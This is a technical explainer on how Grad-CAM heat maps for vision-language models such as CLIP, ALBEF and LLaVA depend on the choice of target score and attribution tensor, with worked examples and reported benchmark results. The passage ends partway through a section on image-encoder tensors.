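# Grad-CAM in vision-language models: which score and which activations a heat map explains

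## What Grad-CAM computes, and the two choices a vision-language model leaves open

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, estimates which regions of an image contributed to a number that a neural network computed from it. It produces a heat map, a coarse grid of importance values that software stretches over the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. Researchers now also apply it to vision-language models, which take in images and text together and can score how well a caption fits an image, answer a question about it or write a description. For a classifier, the user picks a class and convention mostly settles the rest, but for a vision-language model the user must choose which number to explain and which part of the network to read. The heat map depends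 on both choices.

### The method in a convolutional classifier

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. A layer has many filters, and each filter's feature map is one channel of the layer's output. One channel might respond to fur and another to window frames, though in practice few channels respond to only one kind of thing. Deeper layers produce smaller grids and detect more abstract patterns. At the end, the network turns the activations into one score per class.

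Write $y^c$ for the score of class $c$, say "dog", before the softmax (the step that converts all the scores into probabilities). Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$. The gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ measures how fast the score changes when that one activation changes slightly. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all $Z$ positions of the grid, which gives one weight per channel:

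$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\,\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}}{Z}$$

It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative results to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the evidence that raises the score, and reasoned that positions with negative values probably belong to other classes. Without the ReLU, their maps sometimes spread beyond the chosen class. The resulting map is the same size as the feature maps, 14 × 14 for the VGG network they used. Bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring cells, then enlarges it to the size of the image.

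A layer with two channels and four positions is enough to follow the arithmetic.

| Position | $A^1$ | Gradient for $A^1$ | $A^2$ | Gradient for $A^2$ | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Top right | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The gradients of the first channel average 0.5 and those of the second −0.3, so the weighted sum at each position is $0.5A^1 - 0.3A^2$. The top-left cell dominates the map. Both bottom cells end at zero, but at the bottom left the second channel is active and counts against the class, while at the bottom right neither channel is active. The finished heat map therefore does not distinguish evidence against the class from no evidence.

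Averaging also loses differences in the gradient between positions. The first channel's gradient was twice as large at the top left as elsewhere, but the single weight of 0.5 doesn't show this. We call this averaging pooled weighting. The alternative, entrywise weighting, multiplies each value by its own gradient, which in the example gives 2.4, 0.1, −1.0 and 0 before the ReLU. Several of the transformer methods reviewed in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) use entrywise weighting but are still called Grad-CAM.

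For display, software usually subtracts the map's smallest value and divides by its range, so that the brightest cell equals 1. Readers can therefore compare brightness within one map but not between maps, and even a class with a very low score can have a bright spot.

The averaging step makes most sense in a simple kind of network, for which an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), already existed. In such a network the score is a weighted sum of each channel's average activation:

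$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient for channel $k$ is then $w_k^c/Z$ at every position, so averaging discards nothing. Before the ReLU, the values of the map add up exactly to the score, and each cell's value is its exact contribution. In a deeper network the gradient varies with position and input, and Selvaraju and colleagues call the weight $\alpha_k^c$ a partial linearization of everything after the chosen layer. They tested the approximation by masking patches of the image and measuring the change in the score. This is a test of faithfulness, meaning how well a heat map reflects what changes the model's output. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and the masking results was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is a weak correlation, though higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a rival method that works on pixels.

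Grad-CAM needs a layer with a spatial grid and channels that each stand for some visual pattern, because it gives each channel a single weight. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail. In a later version of the paper, they add that the maps get progressively worse at earlier layers, whose filters respond to small local features.

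### Captions and answers in the original paper

In the two formulas, $y^c$ can be any differentiable output, not only a class score. From the start, Selvaraju and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to a captioning model, in which a convolutional network encodes the image and a recurrent network writes the sentence. They differentiated the log-probability of the whole caption. For one photograph, the map covered the pizza and the man but not a nearby woman whom the caption did not mention.

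The later version also includes heat maps for single words. Selvaraju and colleagues checked on 1,000 photographs whether the brightest point of a word's map fell on an object the word names. It did 30.0% of the time. This is a test of localisation, which is how well a heat map overlaps what a person would mark.

For visual question answering, Selvaraju and colleagues differentiated the score of an answer. When the question was about the colour of a fire hydrant in a picture, the map for "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap. They also compared maps for 1,374 question-image pairs with records of where people looked when answering. The rank correlation was 0.136, which is small but above the zero that random maps would give.

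The choice of score was already open in 2016, because a caption, a word and an answer have different scores and therefore different heat maps. The layer was still easy to choose because every one of these models began with a convolutional network.

### Patches, tokens and attention

Most current vision-language models process images with a transformer instead. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translating text, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to images with as few changes as possible. The resulting Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and converts the pixels of each patch into a vector, the patch token. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches $P$ pixels wide yields $N = HW/P^2$ patch tokens. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel-wide patches therefore yields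 196 tokens in a 14 × 14 grid, the same size as the VGG map. The model adds a learned position vector to each token and puts one extra token, called [CLS], at the front of the sequence. The [CLS] token corresponds to no patch. Its final vector represents the whole image and is the only one the classifier uses.

Between the first layer and the last, the tokens exchange information through attention. From each token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with every key by a dot product, and a softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one for each query. The token's output is the sum of all the values, multiplied by these weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d_k$ for the length of a key, Vaswani and colleagues write this as

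$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)V$$

The softmax part is a table of weights, with one row for each token that receives information and one column for each token that supplies it. Each layer computes several of these tables in parallel, one per attention head, and each head has its own learned projections. The base version of the Vision Transformer has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single image produces 144 tables.

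In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence, so for an image with 196 patches and a [CLS] token, each self-attention map has 197 rows and 197 columns. A common way to turn a map into a picture is to take the [CLS] row, drop the entry for [CLS] itself, and arrange the other 196 weights in a 14 × 14 grid.

In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. Vaswani and colleagues used it in translation to let the decoder draw on the source sentence. In a vision-language model, text tokens normally supply the queries, and image tokens supply the keys and values. The cross-attention map then has one row per text token, and the row for "dog" contains that word's weights over the image tokens.

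A transformer has several objects that can stand in for the feature maps $A^k$, but none fits the original assumptions well. Patch tokens have a grid position, and the entries of their vectors can serve as channels. But Wall and colleagues point out that self-attention mixes information across all tokens, so a token deep in the network may carry content from far outside its own patch. Reshaping the tokens into a grid allows them to be displayed as a map, but does not show that the network kept its information in that arrangement. In the last layer, patch tokens may also receive no gradient. Attention maps fit the original assumptions even less well, because a high activation in a convolutional channel indicates that some pattern is present at that location, while a high attention weight indicates that a lot of content passed from one token to another, regardless of what that content was.

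### Three families of model

The simplest vision-language design is the dual encoder, and the best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of image and text. An image goes into one encoder, which is either a convolutional network or a Vision Transformer. A text goes into another. Each encoder reduces its input to a single vector, and a linear projection brings both vectors to the same length. The output is the image-text similarity

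$$s(I,T) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

where $v$ is the image vector and $t$ the text vector. CLIP scales both vectors to length one first, and the dot product then equals the cosine, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains. In training, the model learns to give the true pairs in a batch a high similarity and all other pairings a low one. Image and text meet nowhere before this dot product. CLIP therefore has no internal table that relates a word to a patch.

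A fusion encoder adds such a table. *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduces ALBEF, in which a 12-layer Vision Transformer encodes the image and a 6-layer transformer encodes the text. In a further 6-layer transformer, the multimodal encoder, the text tokens attend to the image tokens through cross-attention in every layer. ALBEF computes two scores. The first is a CLIP-style similarity, computed from the outputs of the two separate encoders before fusion. The second is the image-text matching (ITM) score, which indicates whether the image and text belong together. A small classifier computes it from the [CLS] vector at the end of the multimodal encoder. When ALBEF searches a collection, it uses the similarity to pick a shortlist and the matching score to rank it.

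Generative vision-language models such as LLaVA join an image encoder to a large language model. The language model receives the image tokens and the words of the prompt as one sequence, and its self-attention layers combine information from both. To generate each token, the model computes a logit (a score before the softmax) for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. A twenty-token reply therefore has twenty sets of logits, and a user who wants a heat map for "the answer" has to specify which logit, or which combination of logits, to explain.

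Papers label these families differently. *SurgXBench* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which tests vision-language models on surgical video, lists BLIP as a contrastive model alongside CLIP. But BLIP also has cross-attention and a matching score, and on those grounds it belongs with ALBEF. When reading a heat map, knowing which score the gradient was computed from matters more than the model's label.

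### Target score and attribution tensor

Both formulas contain one number, $y^c$, and one array of activations, $A$. The number is called the target score and the array is called the attribution tensor. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the score with respect to the tensor, then builds the heat map from that gradient and the activations.

Papers do not always distinguish the score from the activations. Wall and colleagues list token activations of the image encoder, self-attention maps, cross-attention maps and "text-conditioned similarity scores" as things to which researchers may apply Grad-CAM. Although the list can be read as a set of alternatives, a similarity score cannot replace an attention map because it is a single number, with no rows and columns to lay over an image. Choosing an attention map, in turn, does not settle which output the heat map explains. (Computing a separate similarity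 between the text and every patch token does produce a grid, but that is a different method and uses no gradient.) Elsewhere in the same paper, Wall and colleagues treat the score and the activations as separate decisions and ask authors to report both. Cheng and colleagues also specify both when they describe their maps as gradients of similarity scores, or of token logits for LLaVA, with respect to features, although "features" does not identify the exact tensor.

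Li and colleagues made heat maps from ALBEF in two ways, each with a different score and different activations. One differentiates the similarity and uses the self-attention maps in the last layer of the image encoder. The other differentiates the matching score and uses the cross-attention maps in the third layer of the multimodal encoder. They tested both on RefCOCO+, a collection of photographs with phrases that each single out one object, by using the heat maps to choose among candidate boxes from an object detector.

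| Target score | Attribution tensor | Validation | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Self-attention, image encoder | 51.58 | 60.09 | 40.19 |
| Matching score | Cross-attention, multimodal encoder | 58.46 | 65.89 | 46.25 |

The second variant is ahead by six or seven points on each part of the data. Both choices changed at once, so some or all of the gain may come from the matching score rather than from cross-attention. A third variant that uses the matching score but reads gradients at the image encoder's self-attention maps would help to separate the two effects. This is possible because the matching score depends on the image encoder's output.

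The architecture limits which scores can be paired with which activations, because a score has a gradient only at tensors on the path from the image to that score. ALBEF computes its similarity before the multimodal encoder runs, so that similarity has no gradient at the encoder's cross-attention maps. CLIP has no cross-attention maps.

### One picture, four pairings

Take a photograph of a dog lying on a white bed, with the caption "a dog on a white bed".

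Suppose first that the target score is CLIP's similarity and the attribution tensor is a layer of patch tokens in the image encoder. The heat map then estimates which patches carry features that move the image vector closer to the vector of the whole sentence. The sentence names a bed as well as a dog, so a bright patch on the bedsheet is not an error. A user who wants a heat map for the dog alone has to change the text, which changes the score being explained.

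Grad-CAM can also explain the same similarity score through the image encoder's self-attention maps, using the row of the [CLS] token. The heat map then highlights patches that the [CLS] token drew information from and for which drawing more would raise the similarity. A patch filled by a dog can still stay dark if its content reached the [CLS] token through other patches in an earlier layer.

In ALBEF, the user can differentiate the matching score and read the cross-attention row for "white". The resulting map shows where the token "white" attended to the image in a way that raised the matching score for the entire caption. That may well be the bed, but self-attention in the text encoder has already mixed information from neighbouring words into the token, so it no longer represents only the colour.

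LLaVA can be given the question "What is lying on the bed?" instead of a caption. If it replies "A dog", the target score is the logit of "dog" when the model produces that word, and the attribution tensor is the image tokens at some layer of the language model. The map estimates which image tokens raised the score of "dog", given the question and the "A" already written. Those words make some answers more likely than others even without the image, but the map doesn't show their contribution to the score because it covers only image tokens.

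## The score being explained: similarity, contrast between prompts, or a match judgement

A vision-language model can compute several scores for an image and a text before generating any words. For the photograph of the dog on the bed, a user could take the gradient of its similarity to "a photo of a dog", the probability of "dog" as against "cat", or a fusion encoder's score for how well the image and caption match. All three scores may be high and still yield different heat maps, because Grad-CAM depends on how a score changes with the activations, which can differ from one score to another.

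In the formulas below, $v$ and $t$ are again the image and text vectors, and a hat marks a vector scaled to length one, so $\hat v = v/\lVert v\rVert$.

| Target score | Formula | What a bright patch means |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | $v\cdot t$ | It adds to the image vector in the direction of the text |
| Cosine similarity | $s=\hat v\cdot\hat t$ | It turns the image vector towards the text |
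| Probability among prompts | $p_c = e^{y_c}/\sum_j e^{y_j}$, with $y_j=s_j/\tau$ | It favours this prompt over the others on the list |
| Contrastive loss | $-\log p$, with the other captions in a training batch as rivals | It favours the true caption over those others, once the sign is reversed |
| Matching logit | $z_+$, from a classifier after fusion | It supports the verdict "match" |

### Dot product and cosine similarity

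The gradient of the dot product with respect to $v$ is simply $t$. Anything that pushes the image vector in the text's direction counts in favour, including a change that makes the whole vector longer without changing what it points at. The cosine removes this effect of length. To differentiate it, write $s = (v\cdot\hat t)/\lVert v\rVert$ and apply the quotient rule:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial v} = \frac{\hat t}{\lVert v\rVert} - \frac{(v\cdot\hat t)\,v}{\lVert v\rVert^3} = \frac{\hat t - s\,\hat v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

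The subtracted term $s\,\hat v$ is the part of the text vector that lies along the image vector. Moving $v$ in that direction changes its length but not the cosine, so the gradient keeps only the remainder, which is perpendicular to $v$. CLIP also has a linear projection $W$ between the last features and $v$, so the chain rule multiplies the gradient by $W^\top$. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, derive this form to describe a classifier's evidence in words. They treat the gradient as the direction in which an image's features must move to fit a given phrase.

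Suppose the image vector is the average of two patch vectors, $(5, 0)$ and $(1, 8)$. Then $v = (3, 4)$, with length 5, and its cosine with the text vector $(1, 0)$ is 0.6. Up to a constant, the dot product assigns the patches 5 and 1, so both appear in the heat map. The gradient of the cosine is $(0.128, -0.096)$, which assigns them 0.64 and −0.64, and the ReLU sets the second patch to zero. The second patch contains a little of what the text describes but much more of something else, so on balance it turns the image vector away from the text vector.

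The two values cancel exactly whenever the image vector is an average of patch vectors, because the gradient is at right angles to that average. A cosine map therefore ranks the patches of one image against each other. Unless every value is zero, some patch will be positive, however badly the text fits. In a real Vision Transformer, the image vector is not a plain average of patches, so the values only tend to cancel. If a program scales the image vector to length one but does not differentiate the scaling step, it uses $\hat t$ as its gradient and draws the dot-product map, mislabeled as cosine similarity.

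Neither score involves a comparison with other texts. Cheng and colleagues show a frame from an operation with the prompt "The grasper is in the image" (a grasper is a kind of surgical forceps). SurgVLP, a model trained on surgical videos, gave this correct prompt a higher rescaled similarity than CLIP and BLIP did, but its heat map lay largely off the instrument, possibly because a sentence about a grasper resembles any picture of an operation. The similarity to a single sentence includes everything the image and sentence have in common, even what doesn't help distinguish a grasper from a hook.

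### Probability among a list of prompts

To classify an image with CLIP, a user writes one prompt per class, such as "A photo of a {label}", and takes the class with the highest cosine, as *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) sets out. A softmax turns the cosines into probabilities. It first divides each by a small constant $\tau$, the temperature, which spreads them out. The resulting logit $y_c$ raises the probability of its own class at the rate $p_c(1-p_c)$, and each rival logit $y_j$ lowers it at the rate $p_c p_j$. For an activation $A$, the chain rule then gives

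$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A} - \sum_j p_j\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial A}\Big)$$

With only "dog" and "cat" on the list, the two probabilities add up to one and the expression shortens to

$$\frac{\partial p_{\text{dog}}}{\partial A} = p_{\text{dog}}(1-p_{\text{dog}})\Big(\frac{\partial y_{\text{dog}}}{\partial A} - \frac{\partial y_{\text{cat}}}{\partial A}\Big)$$

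The bracket is the difference between the two logit gradients, so the heat map explains "dog rather than cat". Pooled weighting only averages gradients, so the channel weights subtract in the same way.

Suppose a layer has two channels, one that responds to a dog's muzzle and one that responds to fur. The channel weights are $(0.6, 0.5)$ for "dog" and $(0.1, 0.6)$ for "cat".

| Patch | Activations | Map for "dog" | Map for "cat" | Dog minus cat | After ReLU |
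|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fur | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Bedsheet | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heat map for the raw "dog" score highlights the muzzle and fur almost equally. The map for the contrast between "dog" and "cat" leaves out the fur, because fur is slightly better evidence for a cat. Both maps are correct, since fur raises the similarity to "dog" but doesn't favor "dog" over "cat".

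Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, prove the general version for image classifiers. Differentiating a softmax probability gives the map for the chosen class minus an average of its rivals' maps, weighted towards the most probable rivals. In CLIP the weights also depend on the temperature. If two rivals have cosines of 0.25 and 0.22, the first gets 95% of the weight at $\tau = 0.01$ but only 57% at $\tau = 0.1$.

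Wang and Wang compared maps from logits with maps from probabilities on a network that tells 200 bird species apart, using photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions that a map marked as positive for this second species, blurred the rest, and measured the species' share of the probability of the top two. The share rose from 0.290 to 0.406 with the regions from ordinary Grad-CAM, which uses logits, and to 0.776 with those from the probability map. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment and found that the share rose from 0.288 to 0.461 and 0.759 respectively. They also report that the logit maps for the two leading species differ mostly in intensity, while the probability maps are almost complementary. Wang and Wang concede that maps from logits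 localise objects better, which makes sense, since much of a bird looks like its nearest relatives and the contrast between species leaves those parts out.

A user can also set the strength of the comparison. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) differentiates $y_c - \gamma y_d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ is 0.6 by default. In the example above, this gives the muzzle 0.54 and the fur 0.14, so the fur is dim instead of dark. The subtraction has to come before the ReLU. If a patch has the value −0.2 for "dog" and −0.5 for "cat", its value for "dog" is 0.3 higher, but subtracting the finished maps would lose this difference because the ReLU has already set both values to zero.

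Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's image encoder and contrasted each bird species with its three closest relatives. This raised their localisation score from 0.582 to 0.629. Masking the brightest 5% of pixels also lowered the correct class's score slightly more relative to its closest rival (0.112 against 0.101), but that measure favours contrastive maps by design. A standard deletion test, which measures only the correct class, showed no difference on the same birds. With CLIP itself, the rival is another prompt. In their example, subtracting "bird" from "red epaulets" gave a tighter map than "red epaulets" alone.

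The map for a prompt therefore depends on which other prompts it is compared with. The fur of the dog in the photograph helps distinguish "dog" from "a bed" but not from "a cat". The list of prompts may also lack a correct answer. If a user gives CLIP only "cat" and "car" for this photograph, the probability of "cat" will probably be high and its map will highlight the dog, because the dog makes the picture more like a cat than like a car.

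### What rescaling hides

The factor $p_{\text{dog}}(1-p_{\text{dog}})$ in front of the bracket scales the map without changing its pattern. Suppose the cosines for "dog" and "cat" are 0.30 and 0.25, which at $\tau = 0.01$ become logits of 30 and 25. The probability of "dog" is then $1/(1+e^{-5})$, about 0.993, and the factor is about 0.007. At equal logits it would be 0.25, nearly forty times larger. The gradient is small because the probability is already close to its maximum of 1.

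The heat map shows none of this, because rescaling for display cancels any positive constant. The muzzle has a value of about 0.003 before rescaling and 1 after it, and its rescaled value would also be 1 if the model were undecided. If the logits were swapped, so that "dog" had a probability of only 0.007, the factor would not change. For the same channel weights and activations, the map for "dog" therefore looks identical whether the model is sure of a dog, undecided or sure of a cat. Printing the probability next to the map lets readers tell these cases apart.

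The factor can also make the map come out blank. When the logits differ by 20, it is about $2\times10^{-9}$, which is below the smallest positive number that 16-bit floating-point arithmetic can hold, so it rounds to zero. Differentiating $y_{\text{dog}} - y_{\text{cat}}$ directly gives the same pattern without the factor.

### Softmax-GradCAM and the background list

The best-known use of the softmax score with CLIP is in segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class. *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes CLIP-ES, a system for training a segmentation model from images labelled only with the objects they contain. It uses heat maps from an unmodified CLIP in place of hand-drawn outlines. Ordinary Grad-CAM on the logits worked poorly because the map for one class spread onto things that often appear with it, such as a cow next to a person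 or the water under a boat.

CLIP's training already includes a softmax, so this confusion needs an explanation. Lin and colleagues suggest that it comes from the captions. A caption often names several things at once, and classes that share a caption never compete with each other during training. They therefore introduced the competition afterwards. Their Softmax-GradCAM replaces the logit in Grad-CAM's weights with the softmax probability:

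$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big[s^c(1-s^c)\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \sum_{c'\neq c}s^c s^{c'}\frac{\partial Y^{c'}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big]$$

Here $s^c$ is the probability, not the cosine, and $Y^c$ is the logit. *Foundation Model Assisted Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023), a later system built on CLIP-ES, writes this logit as the cosine divided by $\tau$. The equation applies Grad-CAM's averaging to the general softmax gradient above. A channel loses weight to the extent that it also raises the logits of other classes.

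Lin and colleagues added prompts for common backgrounds such as water, because object classes are compared only with other entries on the list. A classifier trained on fixed classes would have needed retraining, but CLIP needs only a few more lines of text. They measured the overlap between heat maps and hand-drawn outlines on PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 object classes. Their measure, mean intersection over union, divides the area the two regions share by the total area they cover together, and averages the result over classes.

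| Target score | Mean overlap (%) |
|---|---|
| Logit | 49.4 |
| Probability among the 20 object classes | 53.3 |
| Probability among the object classes and backgrounds | 58.6 |

More than half of the gain came from the background prompts. The full change raised the overlap by 13.7 points for "train", a class often confused with the railway beneath it, and by 22.8 points for "boat".

Another change to the score had an even larger effect. CLIP normally takes its image vector from the [CLS] token, but Lin and colleagues used the average of the patch tokens. With the [CLS] token, the overlap was 43.8, almost 15 points lower. They suspect that the [CLS] token concentrates on the patches that matter most for the image as a whole, while an average treats all patches alike. Because CLIP's own similarity uses the [CLS] token, the best maps in this experiment explain a score that CLIP does not normally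 compute, compared across a list of prompts that the researchers wrote. This is not a problem for producing outlines, but the maps are weaker evidence of how CLIP judged a picture than the overlap suggests, because overlap with an outline measures localisation, not faithfulness.

### The wording of the prompt

Each prompt yields its own text vector and hence its own gradient. Lin and colleagues tried 20 of the templates that CLIP's developers had written for classification. Averaging many templates works better than any single one for classification, but it was not the best choice for heat maps. They traced the difference to pictures with several objects, where a template that makes one object stand out suppresses the scores of the others and so affects their gradients. They measured this effect as a template's sharpness, essentially the variance of the probabilities among the objects present,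 divided by their mean. Templates with lower sharpness tended to give better overlap, and "a clean origami {}" performed best.

The origami template scored best on sharpness and on the fit of its maps, so it can work even if no photograph in the collection shows origami. But to explain why CLIP classified a picture as "a photo of a dog", a researcher has to differentiate the score for that prompt, even if another wording gives a tidier outline.

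The wording of the class name also affects the map. Maps for "person" tended to cover only the face, and Lin and colleagues suspected that CLIP treats clothes as separate from the person. When they used "person with clothes, people, human" instead, the overlap rose from 43.6 to 51.6. Synonyms helped less for other classes, adding 3.4 points for "chair" and one point for "bird".

A contrast between prompts reduces the influence of the template. For two cosine scores, the difference of the gradients is proportional to $(\hat t_1 - \hat t_2) - (s_1 - s_2)\hat v$. Anything the two text vectors share cancels in the first bracket, including the part that comes from "a photo of a".

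### Shared meaning between prompts

That common part is larger than one might expect, and for a single prompt nothing removes it. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, start from a familiar failure. Given a photograph of a horse and a dog and the prompt "sheep", many methods return a confident map over the animals. They explain this through the geometry of the text vectors. Let $A$ be an object in the picture, $B$ an absent one, and $\theta$ the angle between their text vectors. The vector for $B$ splits into a part along $A$ and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it:

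$$\hat t_B = \cos\theta\;\hat t_A + r$$

If the map is linear in the text vector, it splits in the same way:

$$V_B = \cos\theta\; V_A + V_r$$

The map for the absent object then contains a scaled copy of the map for the present one. Their printed proof for Grad-CAM differentiates with respect to the text vector, which would give weights that do not depend on the text. The conclusion still holds for the usual gradient, because the cosine gradient $(\hat t - s\hat v)/\lVert v\rVert$ is linear in $\hat t$ (as $s$ is) and Grad-CAM is linear before its ReLU.

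The size of the copy depends on $\cos\theta$. Across all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, Bilgiç and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.59 and a minimum of about 0.10. The mean of the thousand vectors therefore has a length of about 0.77, whereas the mean of unrelated directions would be close to zero. "Sheep" probably shares with "teapot" much of what it shares with "dog".

The copy does not necessarily dominate, because the remainder can cancel it. Bilgiç and colleagues compared the similarity of two texts with the amount of heat that Grad-CAM produced for the absent one, and found a correlation of 0.35. This was the highest of the five methods tested, but text similarity accounts for only about an eighth of the variation.

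Their remedy, orthogonal semantic projection, changes the text vector before the gradient is computed. It needs a list of distractors. In their main version, a language model writes 40 phrases per class, covering things that look similar, things that appear in the same scenes, and broader and narrower terms. A filter first discards phrases too close to the target, since removing a synonym would remove the target itself. The algorithm then finds the distractor closest to the target vector and removes the target's component along it. It repeats this with the remainder, which it recomputes after each step to be orthogonal to every distractor chosen so far. The final remainder, scaled to length one, replaces the original text vector.

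With a single distractor, this is the same as the subtraction by Zhang and colleagues with $\gamma$ set to the cosine between the two texts. Their default $\gamma$ of 0.6 is close to the ImageNet average for that cosine.

Bilgiç and colleagues tested the projection on 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects. For Grad-CAM on CLIP, the overlap between the map and the outlined object rose from 44.7 to 51.4 for the correct prompt. It also rose slightly, from 33.8 to 34.2, for a prompt naming an absent object, when it should have fallen. They also pooled the pixels of both maps and measured how reliably the object's pixels under the correct prompt ranked above all the others. This score, where 50 is chance, rose from 65.4 to 71.8. The improvement thus came mostly from better maps for objects that were present. With the other ImageNet class names as distractors, the overlap for absent objects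 fell by about one point.

That is a modest result for a method meant to remove the false signal by construction. The projection guarantees that the new text vector has no component along the chosen distractors' text vectors, but this guarantee does not extend to the patches, because their features do not line up exactly with any text. In a study, 200 participants more often recognised which class a map was for, and trusted the maps more, when the researchers had applied the projection.

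If the dog in a photograph raises CLIP's similarity to "sheep", a map that highlights the dog faithfully explains that similarity. It would be a mistake to read the map as evidence that CLIP found a sheep. Orthogonal semantic projection uses a different text vector, so its map explains a different score. That score may be closer to what the user meant by "sheep", but CLIP does not use it to rank or classify the picture.

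### Losses and the matching logit

Some researchers differentiate a training loss instead of a score. CLIP's contrastive loss treats each row of the table of similarities in a batch as a classification problem, in which the model has to pick the right text for an image, and each column as the reverse problem, as *Generative Models* describes. For image $i$, the row part is

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{y_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{y_{ij}}}$$

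The gradient of the contrastive loss is the softmax contrast with the opposite sign, where the caption is compared with the others in the batch. The same photograph therefore gets a different map in a different batch. The loss falls when the match improves, so a user has to negate it before applying the ReLU, or the map will show the evidence against the caption.

Loss gradients are more useful when the researcher deliberately chooses the alternative for comparison. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) did this for image classifiers, using the gradient of a loss to show why a network predicted one class rather than another.

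In a fusion encoder, the classifier behind the matching score outputs two logits, $z_+$ for "match" and $z_-$ for "no match", with

$$p_+ = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_+-z_-)}}$$

The term "matching score" can mislead, because *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for CLIP's cosine similarity, although CLIP has no match classifier. In an example with BLIP, Wall and colleagues differentiate the match logit $z_+$. By Wang and Wang's argument, one logit out of two is an incomplete target, because a patch can raise both and leave the verdict unchanged. The difference between the match and no-match logits, $z_+ - z_-$, avoids this problem. The probability $p_+$ and the loss $-\log p_+$ have gradients proportional to the gradient of that difference, so all three give the same map after rescaling and, for the loss, reversing the sign, whereas $z_+$ alone can give a different map.

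The matching classifier chooses between "match" and "no match" for a single caption, without comparing it to another. For "a dog on a white bed", the dog and the bed can both support a match, and the score doesn't isolate what makes the animal a dog rather than a cat. To find that out, a user can run the model on two captions and take the gradient of the difference between their matching scores. In a model like ALBEF, this is straightforward at the image encoder, which produces the same activations for every caption. The multimodal encoder produces separate cross-attention maps for each caption, so there is no shared tensor in which to subtract the gradients.

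## Reading the map from image-encoder tokens

Applying Grad-CAM to CLIP requires choosing where in the image encoder to take the gradient, as well as which score to use. A base-size Vision Transformer has 12 blocks, and each block computes several tensors with one row per token. Software can reshape most of these tensors into a grid and draw a heat map. The maps differ, and some from the last block are blank regardless of the image.

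### The tensors inside one block

A block receives a matrix $X$ with one row per token, including [CLS]. The tokens first exchange information through attention. Each token then passes separately through a small network, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). A layer normalisation (LN) precedes both steps. It shifts and scales the entries of each token to mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned scale and offset to each channel. The block adds the result of each step to what it already had:

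$$R = X + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}_1(X)), \qquad X' = R + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(R))$$

The output $X'$ becomes the $X$ of the next block. Wall and colleagues list four tensors in this sequence that can be used as a feature map, apart from attention maps and the outputs of single attention heads. The last column of the table applies to scores that depend only on the [CLS] token, as CLIP's does.

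| Tensor | Formula | Content of a patch's row | Gradient at patches in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| First normalisation | $\mathrm{LN}_1(X)$ | The token as it enters attention, rescaled | Yes |
| Second normalisation | $\mathrm{LN}_2(R)$ | The token after attention, rescaled | None |
| MLP output | $\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(R))$ | Only what the MLP adds in this block | None |
| Residual output | $X'$ | Everything accumulated so far | None |

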